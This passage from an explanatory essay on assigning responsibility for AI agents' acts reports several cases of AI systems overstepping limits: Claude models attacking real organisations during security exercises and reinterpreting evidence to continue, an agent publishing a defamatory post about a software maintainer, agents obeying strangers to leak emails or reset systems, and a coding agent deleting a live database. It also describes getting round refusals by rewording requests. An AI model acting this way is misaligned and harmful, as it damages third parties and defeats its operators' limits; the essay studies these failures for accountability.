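A high score on this measure shows that a pattern of behaviour is unlikely to be an accident, whatever its direction, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. The score depends on which outcomes the researcher thinks to measure. Any system that behaves in a fixed way gets the maximum score if its supposed goal is just to take the actions it takes, so MacDermott and colleagues think there is little point in scoring a language model against its own text. A system with a low score may still be pursuing something that nobody measured.

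Both measures were designed with simple worlds in mind. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tested commercial models, and tried to separate how hard a model works towards a goal from how able it is. Their score is:

(actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Picking blocks at random gives 15 cm, the model's skill at measuring blocks should allow 18 cm, and the model builds a tower of 16.5 cm. Its score is 0.5 because it made half the improvement over random picking that it was capable of. Everitt and colleagues estimated what a model was capable of by testing it separately on each part of the job, such as measuring a single block.

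They ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task, with three, four and five blocks. Most fell short of full effort. Every model measured the blocks fewer times when measuring was only part of the task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro took one unreliable measurement of each block, wrote that it should probably take more, and went ahead without them. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. All eight models are now old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones, but the models ranked in roughly the same order on each task, which suggests that the score measures a fairly general trait.

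None of these scores shows who supplied the goal. Everitt and colleagues measured effort only towards the goal in the prompt, and note that training may have given models other aims that compete with it, such as keeping answers short. A model could therefore score close to 1 by doing what its user asked, which is instructed behaviour. Goal-directedness is also only one part of agency. Chai and Railton list it with six other capacities, including planning, learning and autonomy, and treat each as a matter of degree. A strongly goal-directed model may still be poor at planning or need constant supervision.

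Watching an AI system also can't always show how it will behave in new conditions. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) imagine a system that recommends treatments and has learned their effects perfectly for its usual patients. Doctors then want to use it for patients taking a second drug that alters their blood pressure. The paper shows that two different internal models of the disease can fit everything the system has done so far, yet favour opposite treatments for the new patients. Past behaviour can sometimes rule out a choice, but in this case it rules out none. Likewise, an investigator's replays support stronger conclusions about the conditions she reproduced than about any others.

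*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a score measures only how well a formal model fits the system. This is a serious objection to treating such a score as a fact about the machine. It is a much weaker objection to the replay test, which compares how often an act occurs and need not assume that the system has goals.

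### Evidence on stable goals in current models

Experiments have tested different aspects of whether models hold stable goals, with mixed results.

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence in favour. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and had 23 language models choose between them two at a time. They then checked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Choosing by coin toss would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples. The figure fell steadily as models became more capable, and was below 1% in the largest models.

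Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum. In over 60% of cases, the largest models named the option they had ranked highest. More capable models also gave lower ratings to futures in which someone had reversed their strongest preferences, although Mazeika and colleagues say this does not show that current models resist such changes.

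These are statements about imaginary outcomes, and the main experiment forced the models to answer either A or B. A consistent ranking does not establish a goal, because a person can reliably prefer Rome to Paris without ever planning to go. The 60% figure also means that in many cases the model's free choice did not match its own ranking.

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) raises a doubt about the method. It tests whether the results of surveys meant to find particular cultures' values in language models come from the model or from the survey's design. Answers were unstable when the presentation of the questions changed. The paper also questions whether a model's agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on others, and whether prompts can reliably make a model represent a chosen culture.

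The two findings can be reconciled. Mazeika and colleagues presented each pair of outcomes in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always picked the first option would count as indifferent. Averaging can reveal a consistent tendency even when individual answers are unstable. For tracing responsibility, however, the individual answer matters more, because an agent acts on one particular wording rather than an average of many.

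Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested actions rather than opinions in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model, find its way to a goal square one move at a time on 300 grids of various sizes, with ten attempts per grid. They found no significant change in performance when they rotated or reflected a grid, or swapped the start and the goal. The model also succeeded every time it had to fetch a key and open a door on the way, so it could handle a sub-goal.

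The model still picked up the key in 17% of attempts after the door was removed and the key had become useless, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. On grids with two equally short routes, it collected a useless key 67% of the time and reached the goal slightly less often than when there was no key (71% against 76%). Arghal and colleagues had assigned the goal, so the experiment shows that a model can keep pursuing an assigned goal despite superficial changes, and that an object resembling a sub-goal can still divert it. They argue that behaviour alone cannot establish what a model is pursuing, because a failure may reflect a lack of ability, and a model with unwanted aims could behave well when that served those aims. They therefore also examined the model's internal activity and found a rough map of the grid and traces of planned moves.

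Puzzles of this size provide little evidence about what happens to a goal over hours of work. Some of the most detailed evidence comes from accidents.

### The Claude incidents

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during security tests. Each test was a "capture the flag" exercise, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup built by an outside partner left the connection open. None of the prompts listed which systems the models were allowed to attack.

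The models went wrong in different ways:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public library, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used a password leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was nearly the same as that of its fictional target.
- An unreleased research model lost contact with its practice machine, broke into a neighbouring system, and stopped after recognising a real company's name.
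- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the exercise. The command for doing so did not work, and the model later broke into a third party's machine.

This is a borderline case between instructed and self-directed behaviour. People supplied the goal and told the models to attack something, but the models chose whom to attack. Arguably, an order to attack, combined with an assurance that everything was simulated, covered any machine the models could reach. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) leaned towards that view, treating the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models' written reasoning kept referring to the internet as a simulation.

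By September Anthropic had conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on Claude's own statements. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident separately, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly treated incoming evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and that it was reckless about possible harm.

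Anthropic then restarted the episodes at important moments with edited evidence. Permission was the deciding factor for Opus 4.7. The model engaged with the real company's system in 69% of unedited replays, and in 67% when Anthropic added a record showing that the company had existed for years. Opus 4.7 already recognised that the company was real, so further proof made no difference. The rate fell to 23% when the company's system displayed a notice forbidding access, and most of the remaining engagement was only reading. It fell to zero when a note from the operator prohibited access, so one clear sentence from the people running the exercise would probably have prevented the attack.

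Mythos 5 was harder to stop. Adding more signs that the target was real, just before the model committed to its plan, raised the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It still took out-of-bounds actions in about 45% of replays, as before. Only an unmistakable statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by its original route, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

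Changing the model also changed the outcome. At that same moment, Mythos 5 held back in about 23% of replays. Of the newer models, Mythos 5.1 held back in about 85% and Claude Opus 5 in all of them. But Opus 5 almost never held back when Anthropic put it into the research model's episode, just before the attack on the neighbouring system.

Those replays began with another model's decisions already in place, so Anthropic also built a simulated version of the exercise and ran it from the start. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the program running the simulation was trying to provoke bad behaviour. In every harmful run, the model had also written that the systems or people it was dealing with were fake, which this time was true.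 The large gap between Mythos 5 and the other two models is therefore better evidence than any individual rate.

Changes to all three layers could have prevented harm in these incidents. A clear limit in the instructions would have stopped Opus 4.7, an isolated network would have kept every model from reaching real systems, and a differently trained model would have been less likely to do what Mythos 5 did. None of the four incidents would have happened without the mistake in the setup, but that mistake does not explain why models behaved differently in the same situation.

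Anthropic looked for the source of those differences in its training and found no single root cause, but it identified one decision that it now calls a mistake. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible and one without. Employees found the version without these exercises more usable, and Anthropic released it. A later experiment compared the released model with a version given more training of this kind. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, the released model averaged about 4.1 and the other about 2.8.

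Another simulation imitated part of the attack on Hugging Face. None of Anthropic's eight production models carried out the simulated attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat for rewards did so in 38% of runs. Because the task and setup were the same, this is unusually direct evidence that training can produce this behaviour. However, the simulation was much simpler than the real attack.

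The incidents also bear on how long goals and limits influence an agent. Mythos 5 kept at its assigned task for more than 1,800 actions, most of them spent trying to get an account from which to publish its package, but reminders of its limits lost their effect much sooner. When Anthropic inserted a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task, the model stopped immediately in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but it stopped in only 40% if it had taken three more turns since. Anthropic attributes this to a kind of momentum, in which the model continues a course of action largely because it has already started. An investigator who finds a warning early in a long record should therefore not assume that it still influenced the agent hours later.

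Momentum of this kind differs from a goal that the model holds for its own sake. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models was pursuing a goal beyond the task it had set them. That is a developer's judgement of its own products, and it relied heavily on other language models to classify the results. METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently. One of the replays does support Anthropic's conclusion. Its instructions told the research model that it could abandon an impossible exercise without penalty, an option the original instructions had not given, and the model did so every time within four turns of losing its target.

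## Tracing an act to the user who gave the instruction

If replays show that the request made a difference, the investigator then examines the user's responsibility. Suppose a restaurant owner's AI marketing agent posts fifty fake one-star reviews of the restaurant across the road. Her request helped cause the reviews however she worded it, but how much she is to blame depends on the wording, what she knew about the agent and whether she could have stopped it.

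| Her instruction | Wording | Knowledge | Chances to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Post fifty fake one-star reviews of the place across the road." | A plain order, and any attempt to get round a refusal | Whether she knew the reviews would be false | Matter little, because she wanted this result |
| "Wreck their reputation. I don't care how." | Whether she ruled any method out | Which methods she expected, and what the agent had done before | Whether she read its progress reports and let it continue |
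| "Get us to the top of the local rankings by Friday, whatever it takes." | Pressure to succeed, and missing limits | Earlier fake reviews, or warnings from the agent's supplier | Whether alerts reached her, and how soon she acted |
| "Improve our ranking. Don't post reviews, and show me everything first." | Limits that clearly covered this act | Whether she had reason to think the agent would ignore them | Whether she checked its work and stopped it when she found out |

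### Ordering the act, or setting a harmful goal

The first case is the easiest to trace because the order shows what the owner wanted. Attempts to bypass the system's safeguards strengthen the evidence of intent. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, the legal scholar Joshua Krook cites hackers who bypassed Claude's safeguards and used it to attack thirty organisations in 2025, succeeding in a few cases. People who trick a model into helping them will struggle to argue that they saw nothing wrong with the request, unless they were testing the model with permission.

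Under an existing criminal law doctrine called innocent agency, a person who gets someone who doesn't know about the crime to carry it out is guilty as if they had done it themselves. Krook gives the example of Saunders and Archer, a sixteenth-century English case in which a husband gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate part of it and gave the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murdering the child but did not convict the wife, who didn't know about the poison.

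An AI system can take the wife's place in this reasoning because the law does not treat it as capable of a guilty mind. The restaurant owner therefore can't escape responsibility by pointing out that software wrote the reviews. Prosecutors may not need the doctrine, since the law generally treats software as a tool, and someone who uses a tool to commit a crime commits it directly. The doctrine is more useful when an AI agent hires people. Krook imagines a terrorist's AI agent paying strangers to run separate errands, such as buying fertiliser, renting storage space and getting tickets to a sporting event. Each errand is legal, and a stranger who knows about only one of them is an innocent agent, so responsibility traces back through the strangers and the software to the user.

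Responsibility stops with the user only if the user had the state of mind that the crime requires. A husband who gives his wife an apple he believes is safe is not a murderer if she passes it on and it kills someone. The user's state of mind also matters when a system goes further than its user ordered, as when the marketing agent posts the fake reviews and then breaks into the rival's booking system. Krook relies on a 1985 decision about human accomplices, *Chan Wing-siu v The Queen*, and would ask whether the user foresaw the further crime as a possible outcome. The UK Supreme Court rejected that test in *R v Jogee* in 2016. Foresight is now only evidence from which a jury may infer that an accomplice intended to help with the further crime.

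An owner who writes to her AI agent "Wreck their reputation. I don't care how" intends the damage, so the dispute is mostly about whether she also intended the method. That matters for crimes defined by their method, such as hacking, where wanting to harm the victim is not enough to make her guilty. If the agent had posted fake reviews for her before and she had thanked it, "I don't care how" comes close to an order to do the same again. If it had only ever placed advertisements, an investigator would need other evidence that she expected something illegal.

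### Vague instructions and cheating

People can also leave the means open to avoid writing an instruction they would be ashamed of. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this with a game in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and reported each one, earning a bonus of one cent per spot reported. Someone who reported ten sixes would earn 60 cents whatever the die showed.

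The first experiment divided 597 people into four groups. One group reported the rolls themselves, and the others each had a different way of instructing a simple program to report for them.

| Who reported the rolls | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Entered each number | About 95% |
| A program following explicit rules | Stated what to report for each of the six possible rolls | About 75% |
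| A program trained on examples | Chose one of three sets of past reports: honest, partly false or all sixes | About 50% |
| A program given a broad goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second experiment, with 801 people, let participants choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty in each group was almost the same as in the first experiment. Köbis and colleagues think that people cheat more when they can get a machine to cheat for them without telling it to, because this lets them avoid seeing themselves as dishonest.

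The groups had different odds of being honest by chance. The dial had seven settings and only "maximize accuracy" counted as honest, so a person turning it at random would have been honest about 14% of the time. A person choosing at random among the three sets of examples would have been honest a third of the time. The main findings held when Köbis and colleagues compared the reported numbers instead of classifying people as honest or dishonest. But some of the drop may still come from how many dishonest options each group had, and how easy it was to pick one.

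A third experiment supports this reading. In it, 390 people wrote instructions in their own words, as most users of AI agents now do. Only about 25% said they had asked for any cheating, much the same as with explicit rules, so the freedom to be vague didn't by itself make cheating more common. An investigator should look at what the interface offered as well as what the user chose, since someone designed those options. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding interfaces that make it easier for users to claim they didn't know how the machine would interpret their instructions.

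The game also left no honest way to earn more, so even the harmless-sounding instruction to "maximize profit" could only mean misreporting the rolls. Because a restaurant can climb the rankings by serving better food, a similar instruction from its owner is much weaker evidence that she wanted cheating. The evidence is stronger if she demanded results by a deadline she knew no honest method could meet.

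Köbis and colleagues repeated the written-instruction experiment with a tax task. They didn't use the rules, examples or dial this time. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then had to declare their income for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. On average, participants intended machine agents to declare 82.9% of the income and human agents 85.0%, a small but statistically significant difference. The die-roll task had shown no clear difference between what people asked of machines and of humans.

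Human and machine agents differed far more in whether they obeyed. People carried out roughly 25% to 40% of instructions to cheat as much as possible, although refusing cost them money. Four language models from 2023 and 2024 carried out about 95% of such instructions in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task. Because of the models' age, these figures are poor evidence of how often current models refuse. The comparison still matters for tracing responsibility. A human assistant who refuses stops the user's plan, and one who agrees may share the blame, but when software obeys, the user is the only person at that stage who could have refused.

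### Setting a harmless goal

Krook imagines a user who tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and returns weeks later to find that it has set up an illegal pyramid scheme, with a company, hired staff and weekly meetings. He concludes that the user is not criminally liable because the user intended no crime. That may be right for crimes that require intent, but some others require only recklessness, and civil liability for negligence depends on whether the user took reasonable care, not on intent.

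Reasonable care depends on what the user had reason to expect. If the restaurant owner wrote "whatever it takes" after seeing the agent invent praise from customers, she knowingly took a risk. If she had never seen it do anything dishonest, the case against her is weaker, though letting it publish for a week without checking might still be careless. An investigator should also check whether she chose not to look. Someone who turns off alerts because they keep reporting problems can't use ignorance as an excuse.

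The careful owner bans reviews and asks to see everything first. A specific ban is a sensible precaution: when Köbis and colleagues added warnings to instructions to cheat, an explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the user's message worked best, while general reminders about honesty did less. But a ban may lose its effect during a long task, as reminders did in Anthropic's replays of the Claude break-ins, and an ordinary user would have no reason to know that.

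Suppose the agent ignores the careful owner's ban, and she stops it and removes the reviews as soon as she finds them. She helped cause the harm, but she doesn't meet the knowledge condition for blame. Some acts are so far from the task that hardly anyone giving instructions would have anticipated them. Krook cites an agent built at the Chinese company Alibaba that began mining cryptocurrency during training, though it hadn't been prompted to and didn't need to for its task.

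### Contracts made by an electronic agent

Taking care doesn't usually release a user from a contract her agent has made. Suppose the restaurant owner asks her agent to buy 400 wine glasses, and it accepts a supplier's offer of 4,000. In the United States, under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted, electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual reviewed what they did. The federal E-SIGN Act also recognises such contracts, provided that the law attributes the agent's action to the person it would bind. The supplier can therefore hold the owner to the order without proving that she was careless or even knew about it.

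These rules treat the program as the tool of whoever uses it, and they fit best when somebody fixed its behaviour in advance. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered trades that programs on both sides had made at about 250 times the market price. Quoine, which ran the trading platform, argued that the trades were a mistake and that the other side must have known this. The court held that when a program always responds the same way to the same input, the relevant knowledge is what its programmer knew, mainly while writing it. It found that the programmer hadn't known of any mistake and upheld the trades. When a language model negotiates a price itself, no programmer has chosen that price, so the court's test is hard to apply.

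The official commentary on the 1999 Act said that the Act assumed programs working within preset limits, but that autonomous ones might appear during its lifetime and courts could then interpret it accordingly. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law's Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024) attributes a system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties agreed otherwise. The model law binds nobody until a legislature adopts it, and legislatures can choose to include an exception. Under that exception, the other party can't rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. The exception might apply to a supplier who receives an order for 4,000 glasses from a restaurant with thirty seats.

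It can also be unclear whose agent made the contract. In the earlier Lisbon example, the customer asks for the trip but the travel agency runs the booking agent, so either could be considered its user. The rules determine only who is bound by a contract. They don't help the restaurant across the road, which made no contract with anyone and wants someone held responsible for the fake reviews.

### The matplotlib incident

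All these tests require the investigator to know who the user is. In February 2026 an AI agent publicly attacked a volunteer software maintainer, and for days nobody could say whose agent it was.

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. On February 11 he rejected a code change from an AI agent, MJ Rathbun, because the project does not accept contributions from agents acting alone. The agent then published a post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026) that the agent had searched for personal information about him and presented invented details as fact.

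The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that people can install on their own computers and connect to a model of their choice, so no central company could identify the operator or shut the agent down. Shambaugh had to work from the account's public activity. In a later post in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* series, he reported that the agent had been active day and night for 59 hours and had published the attack eight hours into that period. He considered this good evidence that it was acting autonomously. The activity suggests that a program was running throughout, but a person could still have prompted that one post.

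An operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, he called the project a "social experiment" to test whether an agent could contribute to open-source software. He had told the agent to schedule regular jobs for finding projects and submitting code, which could explain why it was active at all hours. *Agents of Chaos*, a study that ran OpenClaw agents that month, found that they rarely took the initiative without such instructions. The operator said that he had neither ordered the attack nor read it before publication. He had also switched between several companies' models so that no single company could see everything the agent did.

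The operator had configured the agent and given it tasks, so he was both deployer and user. If his account is true, he set a harmless goal and the issue is how carefully he set it. The personality file he published included the line "Don't stand down" and an instruction to push back when people tried to intimidate the agent. It also included instructions not to be an "asshole" or leak private information, followed by "Everything else is fair game." Few readers of that file would have predicted a 1,100-word attack on a named volunteer, but many would have expected the agent to quarrel with people who rejected its code. The operator's own messages to the agent were mostly short, and in one he told it to "Respond how you want."

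His conduct afterwards is harder to excuse. He says that when the agent reported negative feedback, he told it to act more professionally. It kept running for six days after the attack appeared. By then the harm was public, so he no longer had to foresee it. Even so, most of this evidence comes from one anonymous person. The personality file also contained an invitation for the agent to edit it, so an investigator would need the earlier versions to know which lines the operator wrote. Shambaugh believes the agent probably wrote the attack on its own.

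A court might have ordered GitHub, the website where the agent submitted its code, to disclose who had opened the account. Getting such an order takes time and money, and the disclosure may reveal only a disposable email address. IST's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences*, which reports on a workshop about agents on the internet, notes that current logins and logs assume an identifiable human behind each action. Noema's *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online* argues that the web will have to verify that an accountable person is somewhere in the chain. A platform could keep that person's name private and release it only to a court, though it would then hold a sensitive list of people who had done nothing wrong.

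Before the attack, open-source projects had started to demand an accountable person. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (Manita and Amari, 2026) compared the rules of six organisations. LLVM, which makes tools for building software, treats the human contributor as the author of any AI-generated code and expects that person to answer reviewers' questions. Matplotlib prohibits autonomous agents and may ban accounts and report them to GitHub. The other four organisations hold "the contributor" responsible without saying what happens when there is no human behind a contribution.

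One of those four was SymPy, a mathematics project to which the same agent had submitted code. SymPy had assumed in its policy that a human was operating any AI tool. Two days after the attack, Manita proposed an amendment to cover agents. By May 7 the proposal was closed and SymPy had not adopted it, although the underlying issue remained open. A ban would have solved only part of the problem. Matplotlib's ban allowed Shambaugh to refuse the code but gave him no way to find the operator, and his refusal prompted the attack.

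### Requests from people who do not own the agent

Even when the operator is known, someone else may have made the request that caused the harm. For *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make OpenClaw agents misbehave. The agents had email accounts, a shared chat service and control of their own virtual computers. Each had an owner, who had set it up and could change its permissions, but other people could also send it messages.

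The agents complied with most requests from these non-owners, including requests to run commands and transfer data when doing so did not benefit the owner. One researcher told an agent called Ash that time was running out, and obtained a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him. He then obtained the full text of nine. The study was designed to show that such failures can happen, not to measure how often they do.

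In another case, a researcher named Natalie asked Ash to keep a made-up password secret, then to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. After she pressed it, Ash offered to reset its whole email setup, which it called a "nuclear" option. She approved the reset twice, and Ash carried it out. The owner had to reinstall the setup, but the email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

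Natalie was the user in that exchange, although the agent belonged to someone else. She made the request, was warned that the reset was drastic, and could have withdrawn her approval. The owner hadn't asked for any of it. If a log recorded only the owner's account, an investigator would trace the act to the wrong person.

The wording of a request can also conceal its purpose. An agent called Jarvis refused when asked directly for the Social Security number in an email, but disclosed the number, along with bank and medical details, when asked for the whole email. Forwarding an email is an ordinary task, so an investigator who read only the second request might conclude that the user's goal was harmless. The earlier refusal, or evidence from outside the log, would show what the user wanted.

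*Agents of Chaos* leaves open whether responsibility for the disclosure lies with the person who requested the emails or with whoever created the agent without enough safeguards. Someone who lies to get private data deserves blame even if the owner was careless. But the owner gave the agent access to the mailbox and let strangers send it instructions, so he may deserve blame too.

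## Tracing an act to the deployer who configured the system

An owner who gives an agent a mailbox and lets strangers write to it acts as its deployer. In a large firm, the deployer may be an IT department that never sees the agent's tasks. A sole trader may configure an agent in ten minutes and then be its only user.

### What each setting can prevent

A deployer's responsibility for an act depends on which settings would have prevented it and whether a careful firm would have chosen them. The travel agency whose booking agent bought a non-refundable room in Lisbon could adjust several kinds of settings.

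Standing instructions are the easiest to change and the least dependable. The agency told the agent to make only refundable bookings, but a model can misread an instruction or lose track of it during a long task. Short instructions leave the agent free to deal with situations nobody anticipated, such as a strike that cancels every refundable flight. Detailed ones cover more cases but are more likely to contradict each other, and then the model in effect chooses which to follow. Replays reveal a bad instruction more easily than a missing one, because the log won't show that the agency never said what to do when, for example, no refundable room is available.

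Tools determine what the agent can attempt. If a booking agent cancels reservations by mistake, the agency has to explain why it gave the agent a tool for cancelling them. Withholding tools can backfire, though. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email, so it reset its whole email setup. An agent that can run commands, as Ash could, can do nearly anything the machine allows. Programmers often grant this power because a coding agent that can't run its own code is of little use. An investigator can compare the tools an agent had with those its earlier work required. A powerful tool that no task needed suggests that nobody considered whether the agent should have it.

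Credentials, such as passwords and access tokens, determine what the agent can do on other companies' computers. The usual advice in computer security is to grant the least access that the job requires, for the shortest time. But someone then has to create a separate token for each job and replace it when it expires, so busy staff tend to reuse one powerful token everywhere. This reuse is easy to recognise in a log, where the agent uses a token that someone issued for another purpose.

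Spending and access limits work regardless of what the model does, provided that the payment system enforces them. They usually cap the loss from an error rather than prevent the error. If the agency allows €300 per booking but sets no daily total, a faulty agent that makes 100 bookings overnight can spend €30,000. A daily limit of €2,000 would prevent most of that loss, but it would also leave customers without rooms on the first day of the school holidays. The limit is useful evidence of foresight because the agency decided how much the agent could lose when it set the limit, even if it did not imagine how the agent would go wrong.

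Approval rules make the agent stop and ask before certain steps. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief on AI agents and conflicts of interest, points out that some agents pause before each action while others run entire workflows unsupervised, and that it matters whether the developer, the deployer or the user makes this choice. If the booking product has no option to pause before payment, the agency may be at fault for buying it but not for leaving the option off. If the agency had that option, an investigator should look for a harmful step that the agent took without asking, and for signs that it asked so often that staff stopped reading the requests.

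Monitoring limits how many mistakes an agent makes after the first, which it can't prevent. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 refund requests a day and wrongly rejects 2% of them. A firm that checks its decisions daily may catch the fault after about 20 customers have lost money, and one that checks weekly after about 140. Close monitoring takes staff time and may mean reading customers' private messages. The clearest sign of poor monitoring is a long delay between the first harmful act and the first human response, especially if customers were complaining in the meantime.

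### The PocketOS deletion

Several of these settings failed together in April 2026, when Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings and payments. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to April 24. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane.

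Crane writes that the agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a version of the system that programmers use for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway. It needed an access token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway accepted it for almost any operation. A single command deleted the live data in nine seconds, along with the backups, which Railway stored in the same volume. The newest backup that PocketOS could restore at the time was three months old. The next morning, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings.

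The agent had written rules, but they fitted the act less exactly than Crane suggests. When he asked the agent for an explanation, it quoted a rule against running destructive "git" commands unless the user explicitly requested them. Git is a program for tracking changes to code, and the agent's deletion request to Railway didn't involve it. A sensible reader would still apply the rule, since wiping a live database is worse than the rule's examples. An investigator could replay the episode to test whether a rule that named databases would have worked better.

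The agent also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. If so, it made a reckless mistake about which data it was deleting, but The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* warns readers to be cautious about details the chatbot itself reported. The command is better evidence, and Railway's own account, Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, includes the same command without disputing it.

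Each of three companies controlled something that could have prevented or reduced the loss.

| Company | What it controlled | What would have helped | What it knew or could have learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | The files the agent could read, and where it kept backups | Storing the token elsewhere; a recent backup with another company | Railway's documentation said that wiping a volume deletes its backups |
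| Cursor | The software between the model and the command | Blocking the command, or asking a person first | Users had reported earlier destructive acts by its agents |
| Railway | What a token could do, and how deletion worked | Tokens limited to one purpose; a delay before deletion | It already delayed deletions that people made on its website |

The case against PocketOS is strongest on the backups. A recent copy kept elsewhere would have saved most of the records whether an agent, an employee or a fire had destroyed the originals, and Railway's documentation contained the warning. The case is less clear on the token. Leaving a working token where an agent can read it is poor practice, but Crane says that Railway gave no sign of the token's wider powers and that he would never have stored it if he had known about them. He could have foreseen trouble with the company's web addresses. Whether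 he should have foreseen the loss of its database depends on how specifically a deployer must foresee a harm to be responsible for it.

Cursor advertised protection that could stop commands from altering or destroying live systems. Crane also cites a Cursor team member's admission in December 2025 of a "critical bug" in another safeguard, after an agent kept going when told to stop. These reports make a further failure foreseeable. But Cursor's fault depends heavily on two facts that Crane does not give: whether the advertised protection was switched on, and whether Cursor had designed it to recognise a deletion request sent to an outside company.

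The best evidence against Railway is that before the accident it had evidently recognised that customers might delete a volume by mistake, but protected only those who did it by hand. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* quotes Railway's explanation that a deletion request sent by a program took effect immediately and irreversibly, while the same action on the website's dashboard had a 48-hour window. According to Crane, Railway had also promoted a service for connecting AI agents to its platform the day before the accident, so it could expect agents to send such requests.

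Railway eventually recovered the data. It now holds all deletions for 48 hours, delays deleting backups, and is making tokens easier to restrict, according to daily.dev's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. American courts generally don't accept repairs made after an accident as proof of negligence, because firms might otherwise hesitate to make them. That rule would not exclude evidence of the protection the dashboard already had.

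Crane wrote his account as an angry customer who had already contacted lawyers, and he says little about his own company's choices. He is more persuasive in his general point that written instructions to a model are "advisory, not enforcing". PocketOS relied on such instructions to guard against a risk it could have reduced by moving a file. Railway did not make the agent, deploy it or give it a task, but its rules allowed a misplaced token to lead to the loss of a database. An investigator who considered only the developer, deployer and user would have missed Railway's role.

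### Moffatt v. Air Canada and Mobley v. Workday

PocketOS chose its suppliers and could read their documentation. Members of the public who deal with a company's AI system have much less chance to protect themselves, and one of them won the best-known early case.

In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the discount within 90 days. It also linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

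Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the idea. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and that Moffatt did not have to check one part of the site against another.

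The decision does not bind other courts, and it does not make deployers liable in every case. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, and the tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. A deployer with good records of testing its system and correcting errors promptly might have a better defence. The chatbot had only answered a question, so the tribunal did not have to consider a system that chose its own course of action.

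*Mobley v. Workday* concerns whether the company that supplies the software can also be held liable. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's recruitment platform and was rejected every time, once at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after applying. He sued Workday in a federal court in California, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. Workday replied that it merely provides tools that employers control.

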